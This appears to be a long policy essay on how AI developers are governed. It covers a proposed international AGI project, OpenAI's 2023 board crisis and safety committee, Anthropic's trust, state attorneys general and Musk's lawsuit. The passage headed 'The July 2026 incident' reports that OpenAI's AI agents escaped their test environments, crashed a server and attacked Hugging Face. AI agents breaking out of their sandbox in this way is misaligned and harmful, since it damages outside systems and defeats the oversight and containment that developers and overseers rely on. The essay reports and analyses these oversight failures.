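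Only the requirement that six founders vote in favor then restrains the United States on major decisions. The proposal's summary includes that requirement, but its draft treaty omits it and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under the draft, the United States could deploy a model, release it to the world or amend the treaty without the support of any other country. A drafter could fix this by restoring the founders' vote or by setting each country's share of the votes separately from its share of the equity.

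### Adding Intelsat's cap

Capping each country's share of the votes at 40%, as Intelsat did, would stop any one country from making ordinary decisions alone, which takes more than half the votes. A country with 40% could still block decisions that need a two-thirds majority, because blocking them takes just over a third of the votes. The same is true of any cap between one third and one half.

| Which shares carry votes | US share of votes | Can the US pass ordinary decisions alone? | Does it have two-thirds alone? |
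| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All equity | 52% | Yes | No |
| Countries' equity only, with companies holding 23% | 67.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Founders' equity only | 77.6% | Yes | Yes |
| Any of these, with Intelsat's cap | 40% | No | No |

If only the nine founders vote and the eight smaller ones have equal stakes, each of the eight has 2.8% of the votes without a cap. The cap takes 37.6 percentage points from the United States and divides them equally among the eight, which raises each one's share to 7.5%.

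The United States now needs two allies to pass an ordinary decision. For a major decision, it needs four allies to reach two-thirds of the votes and a fifth to satisfy the rule about founders. It can still block major decisions, because the others have only 60% of the votes. But seven of the eight other founders together have 52.5%, enough to pass an ordinary decision against its wishes.

Intelsat's alternative rule would also weaken the veto, because it would let all but three of the governors pass a major decision regardless of how many votes they held. Six of the smaller founders could then overrule the United States. A country that pays for more than half of the project would probably resist that rule more strongly than the cap.

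### Speed

Several governments will usually take longer to decide than one company's board, and Forethought counts bureaucracy among its main doubts about an international project. Intelsat's history is more encouraging. It launched its first satellite in 1965, a year after its founding, and covered every continent by 1969. COMSAT, a private American company that Congress created, managed the network and hired other firms to build it. COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before Intelsat's members signed anything, so the members deserve only part of the credit for the early launch.

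Bargaining over power took much longer. Negotiations on the permanent rules began in February 1969, and the rules took effect four years later. A project to build AI would therefore do best with simple interim rules and a contractor that can get on with the work.

Forethought proposes spreading the data centres across the founding countries, with half in the United States, and giving every founding country's leader access to switches that shut them down. This would help safety because one alarmed government could act quickly, without waiting for a vote. But a government could also threaten to turn off everyone's computers in an unrelated dispute, so the treaty would need to say how soon a majority could turn them back on.

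### Keeping secrets across borders

Each additional country gives spies more people to recruit and more buildings to break into. The proposal addresses this risk by encrypting each model and dividing it among the founders, so that nobody can use the whole model unless six of them agree. Nobody has yet shown that this would work for a frontier model in daily use, and Forethought suggests it only "if technically feasible".

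Foreign directors may be able to decide on a release without having the model itself, provided they can see the test results, question the testers and perhaps use the model under supervision. Airbus deals with a similar problem by keeping sensitive French, German and Spanish military work in separate subsidiaries, while its main board sets strategy for the whole company. CERN's members may withhold any information they consider important to their security. A board overseeing AI could not let governments withhold safety test results, because the most dangerous results are often the ones a government would most want to hide.

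American law would also have to change, or at least exempt foreign directors, because a board cannot oversee the United States if its government can use export controls to stop board members from examining a model.

### Most of humanity left out

The nine founding countries have roughly 9% of the world's people. Forethought admits that its list is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but thinks a small group of American allies may be the most that is feasible. It would invite China to join later, and it leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join.

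The 10% of equity for countries in good standing would give them money but very little power. If every country qualified, India would receive about 0.9%, although it has almost 18% of the world's people. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would get a board seat, so India would have to buy more shares to get one, even if its free equity counted toward that 1%.

A better rule, taken from Intelsat, would let five or more poorer countries from the same region share a governor regardless of how much they had invested. Africa and South Asia could then have seats from the start. The United States would lose almost nothing, since these governors could take part in discussions while holding few votes.

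Giving every region a seat does not make a board representative. BTW Media's *Sixteen voting directors and the scale of global claims* argues that a small board like ICANN's is defensible if its authority is narrow, it hears from many groups, outsiders can check its reasons and people can get its mistakes corrected. A project to build AGI could never have authority as narrow as ICANN's.

### Passports and independence

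Nationality is a poor guide to how a director will vote. Elon Musk comes from South Africa and Sergey Brin from Russia, but few people would regard SpaceX or Alphabet as internationally governed. A German director might be an investor in the company or a friend of its chief executive. ICANN's regional rule is also easy to satisfy on paper, because a candidate with two citizenships may choose which one counts. Under that rule, Chris Liddell, an Anthropic director born in New Zealand, could count as being from the Asia and Pacific region if he still has New Zealand citizenship.

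A limit on the number of directors from any one country protects against a single government pressuring most of the board at once. Directors who live in the United States and work for American companies all depend on the same officials for contracts, licences and fair treatment. If an American president threatened to ruin the company, a director in Seoul or Nairobi would have less to fear personally. For that purpose, where directors live and earn their money matters more than their citizenship. A developer that adopted regional limits should therefore count directors by residence and apply the usual tests of independence.

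### Why would the United States agree?

The United States has most of the leading developers, so no shared project of this kind can succeed without it. Forethought thinks the country might join to share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Every maker of the most advanced chips needs machines from the Dutch company ASML. Allies could threaten to withhold such equipment or to build a rival project, although Forethought concedes that many of these threats look unlikely today.

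The United States has shared control of an important technology before. It had the money and technical lead to build its own satellite network, but it joined other countries in creating Intelsat. According to Forethought's history of Intelsat, the United States wanted to beat the Soviet Union in the contest for influence abroad, and a system that other countries had joined willingly served that aim better. American support weakened after the Cold War, competition from cables and other satellites grew, and members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

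The United States has more reason to want allies in AI than it did in satellite communications, because it depends on them for chips. But it also has more reason to keep control, because frontier models matter more to its military now than satellite telephone calls did. In 2026 the Pentagon punished an American company for insisting on two limits on the use of its models. The same government seems very unlikely to accept a rule that would let any four foreign governments block a deployment.

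The United States would be more likely to join if its partners gave up that power, but they would then gain little beyond a share of the profits. Intelsat's members dealt with this by letting the United States dominate at first and requiring new negotiations later. Forethought copies the idea and sets the deadline for permanent rules at five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. That is probably too late. Intelsat's other members could still bargain in 1969 because a global network needed ground stations in their countries. A country that already controlled AGI might need its partners much less, so the partners would do better to settle the permanent rules before anyone builds it.

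## Whether formal control holds under pressure

Each arrangement described so far gives somebody a legal power, such as choosing directors, halting a release or vetoing a sale. The six views differ on how effective such a power is once investors, employees or a president want something else. The case for control by a charity or a trust depends on the power being effective, because the directors and trustees have little else to rely on, whereas a founder often has the loyalty of the staff as well as the votes. People who want rules set by law tend to doubt that any private arrangement would survive a dispute over billions of dollars.

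The main cases at AI developers are these:

| Case | Who held the formal power | What they did with it | Who pushed back | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind, to 2021 | Google, as owner | Refused to share it | DeepMind's managers | Google kept control |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | The charity's board | Dismissed the chief executive | Staff, Microsoft and other investors | The board took him back |
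| OpenAI, 2024 to 2025 | The charity's board | Proposed to give it up | Two attorneys general and campaigners | The charity kept control |
| OpenAI, delayed models | The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Formally asked for two delays | Nobody, according to its chair | Both delays happened |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | The SSC | Unknown before the attack | Nobody known | The SSC oversees the investigation |
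| Anthropic, Mythos model | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Reportedly gave advice | Nobody known | A limited release |

### Google DeepMind's failed bid for independence

When Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, it gained the right to choose the laboratory's directors. DeepMind's managers later tried to win back some of that power. They suggested several arrangements, including a partial spinout and a legal structure that nonprofits use (Singh, 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*). Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in late April 2021. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work.

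Formal control held completely in this case because it belonged to Google, the owner. DeepMind's managers could try to persuade Google or threaten to leave, but they are not known to have threatened to leave together. Google paid for the research and had no duty to give anything up. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, which made DeepMind less separate.

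A laboratory has the most bargaining power before it sells itself. DeepMind reportedly obtained the promise of an ethics board as part of its 2014 sale, but an ethics board cannot choose or remove directors.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's charity had much stronger rights than DeepMind's managers. Its board could dismiss the chief executive without asking any investor. In November 2023 the board had six members: Sam Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people who did not work there (Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner).

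On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. Brockman left with him. By the end of the weekend the board had appointed one interim chief executive and replaced her with another.

Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, drew up a backup plan within a day. The American Bazaar reports that Microsoft was ready to move OpenAI's top executives and much of its staff into an organisation Microsoft controlled. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, tried to hire Altman and Brockman and to keep them from founding a company or joining Google or Elon Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News. Microsoft then offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that nearly all of the 770 employees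 threatened to accept.

Five days after the dismissal, the board voted to bring Altman back, and Sutskever voted with the rest. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed.

No court overturned the dismissal, and the investors had no vote on it. The directors gave way because they expected to be left controlling a company without staff.

The threat was credible because the employees knew how to build the models, and Microsoft already supplied the supercomputers and held a licence to use OpenAI's technology and sell products based on it. A new laboratory inside Microsoft could have continued much of the work, leaving the charity with the name, the legal rights and the mission.

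Employees also had money at stake because they held equity in the business. TIME reports that the dismissal seemed likely to sink a valuation of more than $80 billion. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 article in the Harvard Law Review, calls such employees "superstakeholders" and predicts that they will care more about profit than about a social mission.

The employees' equity would have lost much of its value if they had all gone to Microsoft, so they stood to gain from the threat mainly if the board gave in. Joining also carried little risk, unlike resigning alone, because a board cannot punish 700 people at once. Many of the staff may have signed because they trusted Altman, or because nobody had told them why he had gone. Nobody can tell from the signatures how much each motive counted.

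### What the 2026 trial added

Several of the people involved testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he lost before a jury in May 2026. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), a Californian news site, Sutskever had written a report on Altman at the request of other directors. It accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment not conducive to developing safe artificial general intelligence (AGI). The board relied partly on this report when it voted, but did not publish it when employees and investors asked for reasons.

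Sutskever testified that he changed his mind because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. The Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI* reports that Nadella said he never received "a specific answer" about why the board had acted, and that he described the episode as "amateur city". Musk was also suing Microsoft, so Nadella had a reason to present the company as reacting to other people's disorder.

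Republic World's *'Amateur City'* reports that Nadella also acknowledged opposing Diane Greene, a former Google executive, as a candidate for OpenAI's new board because of her ties to Google. Microsoft, an investor with no vote or seat on the charity's board, had tried to influence who would sit on it.

In a video deposition, Toner said that OpenAI's original mission was "deeply related" to safety, according to Courthouse News. She and another former director said they had raised concerns about the company's safety processes. The board's public statement in 2023 mentioned only Altman's candour, so employees who shared those concerns had little reason to think that safety was a factor in his dismissal.

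### The reversal of May 2025

A year after the crisis, the charity's own board, which now had different members, put the charity's control of OpenAI at risk. In December 2024, after new investors had demanded changes to the company's structure, OpenAI proposed to reduce the charity to a minority shareholder.

The directors were willing to give up their power, so the resistance had to come from outside. Former employees, charities and Musk opposed the plan, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware mattered most, because they could take the charity to court. OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025 without a judge having to rule on it. The company said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general.

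The investors got most of what they wanted anyway, because OpenAI removed the profit caps and issued ordinary shares, the two changes their terms required. Piedmont Exedra reports that Microsoft also gained rights to technology OpenAI develops after reaching AGI, which its earlier contracts had excluded, and now owns more of the company than the charity does. The investors therefore never had to decide whether to withhold money over the charity's power to appoint directors. If they had also insisted on ending that power, the attorneys general would have faced a harder decision, because refusing might have left OpenAI short of money.

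Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, expects the pressure to return when OpenAI sells shares to the public. He told Gioino that if the structure lowers the price investors will pay, OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement. Not For Private Gain cites reports of an offering in 2027 or sooner. It asks OpenAI to confirm that the charity's power over directors and the SSC's contractual rights will both survive the listing.

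The episode supports the view that a legal right is safest when someone other than its holder can defend it. Only the directors defended their decision in 2023, but in 2025 two state officials defended the charity's control against its own directors.

### The safety committee's record

Besides the two delays it formally requested, the SSC has delayed models by asking for more information before its final review. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that this had happened on many occasions. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, report that he estimated about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety.

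The informal delays may be the more useful evidence. A committee can ask for another test result without accusing anyone of recklessness, and the engineers can comply without losing an argument. But Kolter's account leaves out which models the SSC delayed, for how long and why. Some of the delays may have come before October 2025, when OpenAI promised the committee a contractual right of approval.

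Two accepted requests are weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to an unwelcome one. If the company resisted half of all such requests, it would still accept two in a row a quarter of the time. The requests may also have been easy to accept, if each meant only a week's delay or if the engineers already wanted more time.

### The July 2026 incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested the SSC's oversight in a different way, because the danger came from models that OpenAI had not released. The public knows only about the committee's role after the attack, when OpenAI said that the SSC was overseeing the company's investigation. The public does not know whether the committee was aware of OpenAI's earlier failures to keep AI agents inside their test environments.

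Staff had several occasions to tell it. According to Not For Private Gain, which draws on OpenAI's own technical report:

- On 27 June, the employees handling the problem linked suspicious activity to a test of the models, but advised that stopping the test "was not required".
- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. The company repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.
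- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly. Only then did OpenAI realise that its own models were responsible, about a week after the attack.

If nobody told the SSC about any of this before the attack, the fault lay in how OpenAI passes on bad news, and more independent staff would help the committee. If somebody did, the committee either thought the tests could safely go on or failed to get them stopped, and it would need different members or clearer powers over testing.

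OpenAI's rules gave employees little help in deciding when to involve the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The company's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, did not mention that the SSC could order safeguards or stop a model's deployment, because OpenAI agreed to those terms six months later.

After the attack, OpenAI slowed the training of its models, promised new safeguards and said it would revise the framework. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. It has not said whether the SSC asked for the slowdown or approved the restart. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to answer such questions in its first yearly report on its mission.

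A committee of part-time directors also depends on employees who are willing to speak up. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported that the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

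It is not publicly known whether the SSC or either of OpenAI's boards had any part in the dismissals. The researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the case had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If they are right, the SSC will hear less from the people best placed to warn it, even though its legal powers have not changed. The committee could reduce that risk by reviewing any dismissal of a safety researcher before it takes effect and interviewing the employee without managers present.

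### Anthropic's trustees and the Mythos model

Anthropic's trustees are not known to have removed a director or publicly opposed the company. Their known influence, apart from appointments, is advisory. The LTBT advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risks and effects on society, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*, which covers the physicist Christopher Stubbs's appointment as a trustee in October 2026. The trustees also see Anthropic's reports on a model's abilities and safeguards before the model is released.

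In spring 2026 they reportedly advised Anthropic to limit the release of Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In early April, the company gave a preview to nearly 50 partners, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, instead of selling the model to everyone. It later invited about 150 more organisations, including power, water and telephone companies, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Anthropic said that for most of these partners, a successful attack could affect more than 100 million people.

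The company did what the trustees reportedly advised, but it had strong reasons of its own. A public release could have helped criminals break into its customers' systems, and a limited one gave the partners time to repair their software. Nobody has published the advice or said whether the company's leaders had already decided.

The trustees were also in a weak position to insist, because their appointees did not yet have a board majority when Anthropic announced the limited release. If the company listened to them anyway, that would suggest a good relationship, but it would not show that the trust's legal power had any effect.

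Anthropic's restraint lasted about two months, during which it had said it was working "as quickly as we can" to release models of this kind safely. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it released one on 9 June. The trustees' opinion of that decision is not public. Three days later, the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone, a much more drastic step than any the trustees are known to have proposed.

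A harder decision may be coming. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. The trustees have not publicly said what they think.

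These doubts could change whose side the staff take. In 2023 OpenAI's employees used their power to reverse a decision that its directors had made at least partly for safety. Employees who refused to work on a launch they considered dangerous would give trustees or a safety committee the support that OpenAI's board lacked. But their shares give them a reason not to refuse, since a long delay could lower the price. Nobody knows how many worried employees would accept that loss.

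### Did money and staff win, or did the board fail?

Many people concluded from the 2023 crisis that investors and staff can override any formal right. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* says that a drift toward profit may be "inevitable" at companies like OpenAI. Founders, large investors and employees with shares can each pressure directors who put the mission first, and the company will eventually need more money.

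Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, agree that people appointed to guard a mission may do too little, but warn that they may also act rashly and harm both the investors and the mission. This is because they answer to nobody, and no bonus can reward them for serving a goal as vague as benefiting humanity. The paper cites OpenAI's 2023 board as an example. The directors nearly destroyed the company and failed to remove Altman, and several of the researchers most concerned about safety later left to start ventures that could compete with OpenAI.

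The paper's other example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an 11-member board on which nine directors chose their own successors. They had authority over the social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever ran the business and appointed the chief executive. In 2021 the board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that the company would not renew its Israeli distributor's licence, because it did not want its ice cream sold in the West Bank. A year later Unilever enabled the distributor to keep selling there permanently. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company.

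Unilever already controlled the staff, the money and the chief executive, so it could bypass the board without removing any of its members. Microsoft could have bypassed OpenAI's charity in much the same way in 2023.

Fried and Reiter's case has weaknesses. It rests on two failures, one of which, an ice cream company's dispute over the West Bank, is a distant comparison for an AI safety decision. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes. Their verdict that the OpenAI board set back its own cause looks less certain now than it did in early 2024. Although OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to control very powerful AI, soon after Sutskever left in May 2024, Kolter testified that other teams had taken over some of the research. The SSC, which OpenAI created after the crisis, has delayed models,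 and the charity's board now includes two safety researchers.

Another explanation for the events of 2023 is that the directors prepared and explained themselves badly. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal and concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their authority. It also found that they had moved too fast, without warning important partners, completing an inquiry or letting Altman respond. WilmerHale was working for the board that replaced them, but Nadella's and Sutskever's testimony at the trial fits its criticism of the process.

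A better-prepared board would have taken several steps before announcing anything:

1. Finish the inquiry and hear Altman's answer to it.
2. Find a successor whom the staff trusted and who had agreed to serve.
3. Write a public explanation with enough detail to persuade a doubtful employee.
4. Decide what to tell employees about their shares and customers about their service.
5. Work out how long OpenAI could operate if Microsoft turned against it.

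Each of these steps would have meant telling more people about the plan. Altman might have heard about it and rallied the staff before the vote, and a detailed public accusation might have led to a lawsuit. The directors may have moved quickly because they thought they would get only one chance.

Three facts favour the view that investors and staff would have prevailed anyway. Microsoft had a plan within a day, before anyone could know how well the board would explain itself. Nearly all the staff had equity to protect. And Altman kept his job when the contents of Sutskever's report came out at the trial in 2026, although by then the accusations were more than two years old and a different board was judging them. People who saw the crisis up close also seem to have lost faith in this kind of structure. Sutskever and Mira Murati, the first interim chief executive, both later founded AI companies,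 and Gioino reports that neither gave a separate group the power to override investors.

Other evidence suggests that the side with the money does not always win. Sutskever testified that Musk wanted control of any for-profit company OpenAI set up, and most of the economic interest in it, when the founders badly needed money for computing. They could not agree, Musk left the board in early 2018, and the others went ahead with the nonprofit. In 2025 OpenAI's charity kept its power to appoint directors, which it had earlier agreed to give up. Ben & Jerry's independent board says that it objected in 2008 to closing a plant in Vermont, and that Unilever then kept the plant open.

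The two explanations of the 2023 crisis are compatible. The board collapsed within five days because it was poorly prepared, and it needed to prepare much more than an ordinary board because it depended on staff and Microsoft. Directors who dismiss a chief executive usually have the support of large investors, so staff can expect their shares to keep their value. If directors have told investors that a mission comes before profit, they cannot count on that support and have to win over enough of the staff, the customers or the public beforehand.

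Whether formal control holds also seems to depend on the kind of decision. The powers that held were mostly narrow, such as asking for a delay or objecting to a plant closure, and the other side could accept them without losing its leader or its business. Altman's dismissal, by contrast, threatened nearly everyone at OpenAI. This evidence suggests that the SSC is more likely to succeed in postponing a launch for a month than the charity is in replacing a popular chief executive. The LTBT would also find it difficult to replace one, and it needs the founders' cooperation to choose the seventh director.

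### What a handful of cases cannot show

Outsiders hear about failures of this kind but often not about successes. They know about the Vermont plant only because the Ben & Jerry's board mentioned it in a lawsuit, and about the SSC's two requests only because Kolter had to testify. A power can also work without anyone using it. If OpenAI's managers expect the SSC to refuse a risky launch, they may never propose one, and the committee's influence will leave no record. The shareholders' power to override Anthropic's trustees can work the same way. Fried expects the trustees to back off if investors strongly object, so the trustees' silence could mean either that they agree with the company or that they doubt they could win.

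The cases are also not independent. Most come from OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders had all worked there before they designed their own structure. Later boards have also learned from OpenAI's dismissal and reinstatement of Sam Altman in 2023. The next directors who want to dismiss a chief executive will probably have a successor and a statement ready, and the chief executive will know how much a letter from the staff can achieve.

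None of the developers' boards, committees or trusts is known to have held back a finished model for months, against the chief executive's wishes, while a competitor took the company's customers. OpenAI and Anthropic designed their structures for that situation. Outsiders would learn more from a record of one such refusal, with written objections and a visible outcome, than from several more years in which everybody agreed.

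## Who can enforce a developer's mission

If a board gives in to investors or staff, or never resists them, someone outside the board may still be able to go to court. A mission legally binds directors only if such a person exists and is willing to act. Supporters of a charity rely on elected officials to do this, while supporters of a trust rely on whoever the trust's documents allow to sue. If a founder's company has no written mission, nobody has anything to enforce. People who want rules set by law would have a regulator enforce them.

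### Attorneys general

A charity's beneficiaries are too numerous or too vaguely defined to sue its directors, so the state's attorney general is responsible for enforcing its mission. The attorneys general of Delaware and California both supervise the OpenAI Foundation.

California can supervise the Foundation even though it is a Delaware corporation. A state law on charities covers nonprofit corporations from outside California if they do business or hold assets in the state. In its 2025 memorandum with the California Attorney General, OpenAI agreed that the Foundation operates and holds charitable assets there. If the Foundation moved all its operations and assets to Texas, the law might no longer apply, but the memorandum still would because OpenAI cannot end it alone.

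The memorandum sets no fines or other remedies, so if OpenAI broke the terms, the attorney general would have to ask the San Francisco court to order compliance. The simplest case would be the company's first public report on its mission, which appears to be late. A judge could set a date for it, although the attorney general would probably raise it first at a quarterly meeting with the company. If the Foundation gave up its right to appoint directors without the required notice, the attorney general could ask the court to block or reverse the change.

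The attorney general could also challenge the restructuring itself. California promised not to object on the condition that OpenAI had left out no important facts. If OpenAI did leave any out, the state could argue that it is now free to object. A court would hesitate to undo the restructuring after SoftBank alone had invested $41 billion, so the threat would probably be most useful for obtaining new promises.

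Both attorneys general can also sue the Foundation's directors for neglecting the mission. This power comes from charity law and predates the memorandum, but it covers only the charity's board. Not For Private Gain (2025), a letter to the two officials, warned that they had no direct authority over a public benefit corporation whose directors put profit first, unless those directors committed a crime. Dismissing the directors might not help, because their replacements would have the same duty to balance profit against the mission and might feel bound to make the same choice.

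OpenAI's final terms dealt with this problem only for safety and security, where the company's directors must consider nothing but the mission. An attorney general would therefore have a fairly strong case against the Foundation if it let the company release a dangerous model, but a weak one if it let the company charge prices that poor countries could not afford.

### The Hershey sale of 2002

One attorney general has used these powers to keep a charity in control of a large company, against the wishes of the charity's trustees. The Milton Hershey School Trust, in Pennsylvania, pays for a boarding school for poor children. In 2002 it owned just over 30% of the chocolate maker Hershey and, through shares with extra votes, controlled more than three quarters of the vote. The trustees decided to sell because they thought it was too risky to have about half of the trust's wealth in one company.

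*Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) recounts how Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on 25 July, the day the news broke, and how residents and workers in the town of Hershey began to protest. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, opposed the sale, although his office had earlier urged the trust to diversify its investments. Fisher was also running for governor, and his opponent was also against the sale.

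On 12 August Fisher asked a local court to bar any sale without the court's approval. On 4 September the judge temporarily blocked the sale, reasoning that a buyer would probably cut jobs and close plants. The order came 23 days after the request, while OpenAI must give California only 21 days' notice before a change of control.

The trustees appealed, but on 17 September they voted 10 to 7 to reject every bid. The highest was $12.5 billion from the chewing-gum company Wrigley, which had promised to keep the local factories open. Hershey's shares fell the next day from $73.81 to $65.00. Ten of the 17 trustees left the board that autumn, and Pennsylvania passed a law that makes such sales much harder.

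The trustees argued that the charity benefited the public by running a school, and that nothing in its founding document made it responsible for the local economy. Fisher answered that the public at large was the real beneficiary of any charitable trust, so its trustees were not allowed to harm the public in managing it. The judge based the decision mainly on the harm to employees and the community.

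### What blocking the sale cost

Klick and Sitkoff used an event study to estimate the effect on Hershey's value. An event study measures a share's abnormal return, which is the difference between its movement on the day of some news and the movement expected from the rest of the market. News of the sale produced an abnormal return of 25.5%, and its cancellation produced one of nearly −12%.

A study of one company can mistake ordinary ups and downs for the effect of news, so the paper compared both days with 600 others chosen at random from the years before and after. Movements as large as these were extremely rare. The fall on the day of the judge's order was less unusual and, by this test, could have been chance.

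The paper estimates that blocking the sale cost shareholders as a whole about $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust. With the margin of error, the total ranges from $2.4 billion to $3 billion and the trust's share from $760 million to $940 million. These figures look too high, because Klick and Sitkoff multiplied the 25.5% return by Hershey's market value after the shares had jumped, and a return is a percentage of the price before the jump. Based on the earlier price, the total loss was about $2.2 billion and the trust's share was just under $700 million.

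Even the smaller figure is a large loss for a school, and it was caused by the official whose job was to protect the school's money. The figures are less useful for judging whether society lost. Investors may have expected better management, but they may also have expected a buyer to pay too much or to save money by dismissing workers, in which case part of the shareholders' gain would have been somebody else's loss. Klick and Sitkoff also say they do not consider every intervention by an attorney general as clumsy as this one.

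### Local voters and a worldwide mission

Fisher's campaign ran television advertisements saying he had saved more than 6,000 jobs at Hershey, but he lost the election by almost ten points. Klick and Sitkoff quote the legal scholar Evelyn Brody's joke that political cynics think "A.G." stands for "aspiring governor". They fear that attorneys general will ignore most charities, because supervising them wins few votes, and will serve local voters when a case becomes famous.

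OpenAI is famous, so neglect is a smaller danger than California's local interest in the company. That interest is plain from the memorandum, which opens with OpenAI's thousands of jobs in the state, its contribution of more than $1 billion a year to the economy and the taxes it will pay. The first promise listed is to keep both headquarters in California.

Suppose the Foundation concluded that its company should stop training new models for a year, and the company planned to dismiss 2,000 people in San Francisco. The pause might make people everywhere safer, but the dismissed workers would vote in California. An attorney general could use Fisher's argument and point out that, under the memorandum, the Foundation's charitable assets benefit the people of California. It would be even easier for an attorney general to do nothing if the company's conduct mainly harmed people abroad, who have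 no vote in either state.

The best evidence on the other side comes from 2025, when OpenAI's own directors proposed to give up the charity's control and two elected officials helped to preserve it. Voters disliked the idea of a charity handing over its assets, so defending the mission also served the officials' political ambitions on that occasion. Having two supervisors also helps, because one of them, Delaware, has few OpenAI jobs to protect. But neither official has yet had to choose between the mission and a large local employer.

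### Musk's claim as a donor

Donors know what a charity promised them, and a rich donor can pay for a long lawsuit. By 2008, almost half the US states, including California, let donors as well as the attorney general sue to enforce a charitable trust, according to Klick and Sitkoff.

Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and sued it in federal court in August 2024. He accused OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and he accused Microsoft of helping them. Fortune (2026) reports that he wanted the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and send $150 billion to a charitable trust. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he also asked it to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts.

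To sue OpenAI, Musk had to show that his gifts had created a charitable trust, meaning he had given the money for a specific purpose. Having helped to found OpenAI was not enough. He says he gave on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, told Fortune (2025) that without a binding contract a donor cannot stop a charity from becoming a business.

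In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued, because whether a trust existed was "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She indicated that if one did exist, she would be inclined to stop the business from escaping the charity's control.

OpenAI (2025) then argued that Musk had no right to sue because his cash donations had passed through an intermediary. Gonzalez Rogers rejected that argument in January 2026 and let the case go to trial (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*). The ruling helps other wealthy donors, who often give through intermediaries.

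### A verdict about timing

After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to decide that Musk had sued too late. The verdict form began with the time limit, so they never reached his allegations that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission (Daily Journal, 2026).

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so the parties disputed whether his claim arose before August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed the caps on investors' profits.

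The jury was only advisory, because a judge normally decides claims of this kind. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day and dismissed the claims. She told the court that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding, according to Michigan Public (2026).

The court did not decide whether OpenAI had breached its mission or whether Musk's gifts had created a trust. Both sides have talked as if it had, each asserting something the jury did not find. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said the jury had found Musk's account to be "stories, not facts". Musk wrote that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*.

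Musk promised to appeal, but a losing party must usually wait until the court has dealt with every claim, and the claims by Musk and xAI that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition are still open. On 19 May he asked for a separate final judgment on the charity claims so that he could appeal at once. As of August, the judge had not granted one and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. xAI's appeal against OpenAI is in a different case, about trade secrets. A court-appointed mediator is also trying to settle the whole dispute, and a settlement could end it before any higher court hears the charity claims.

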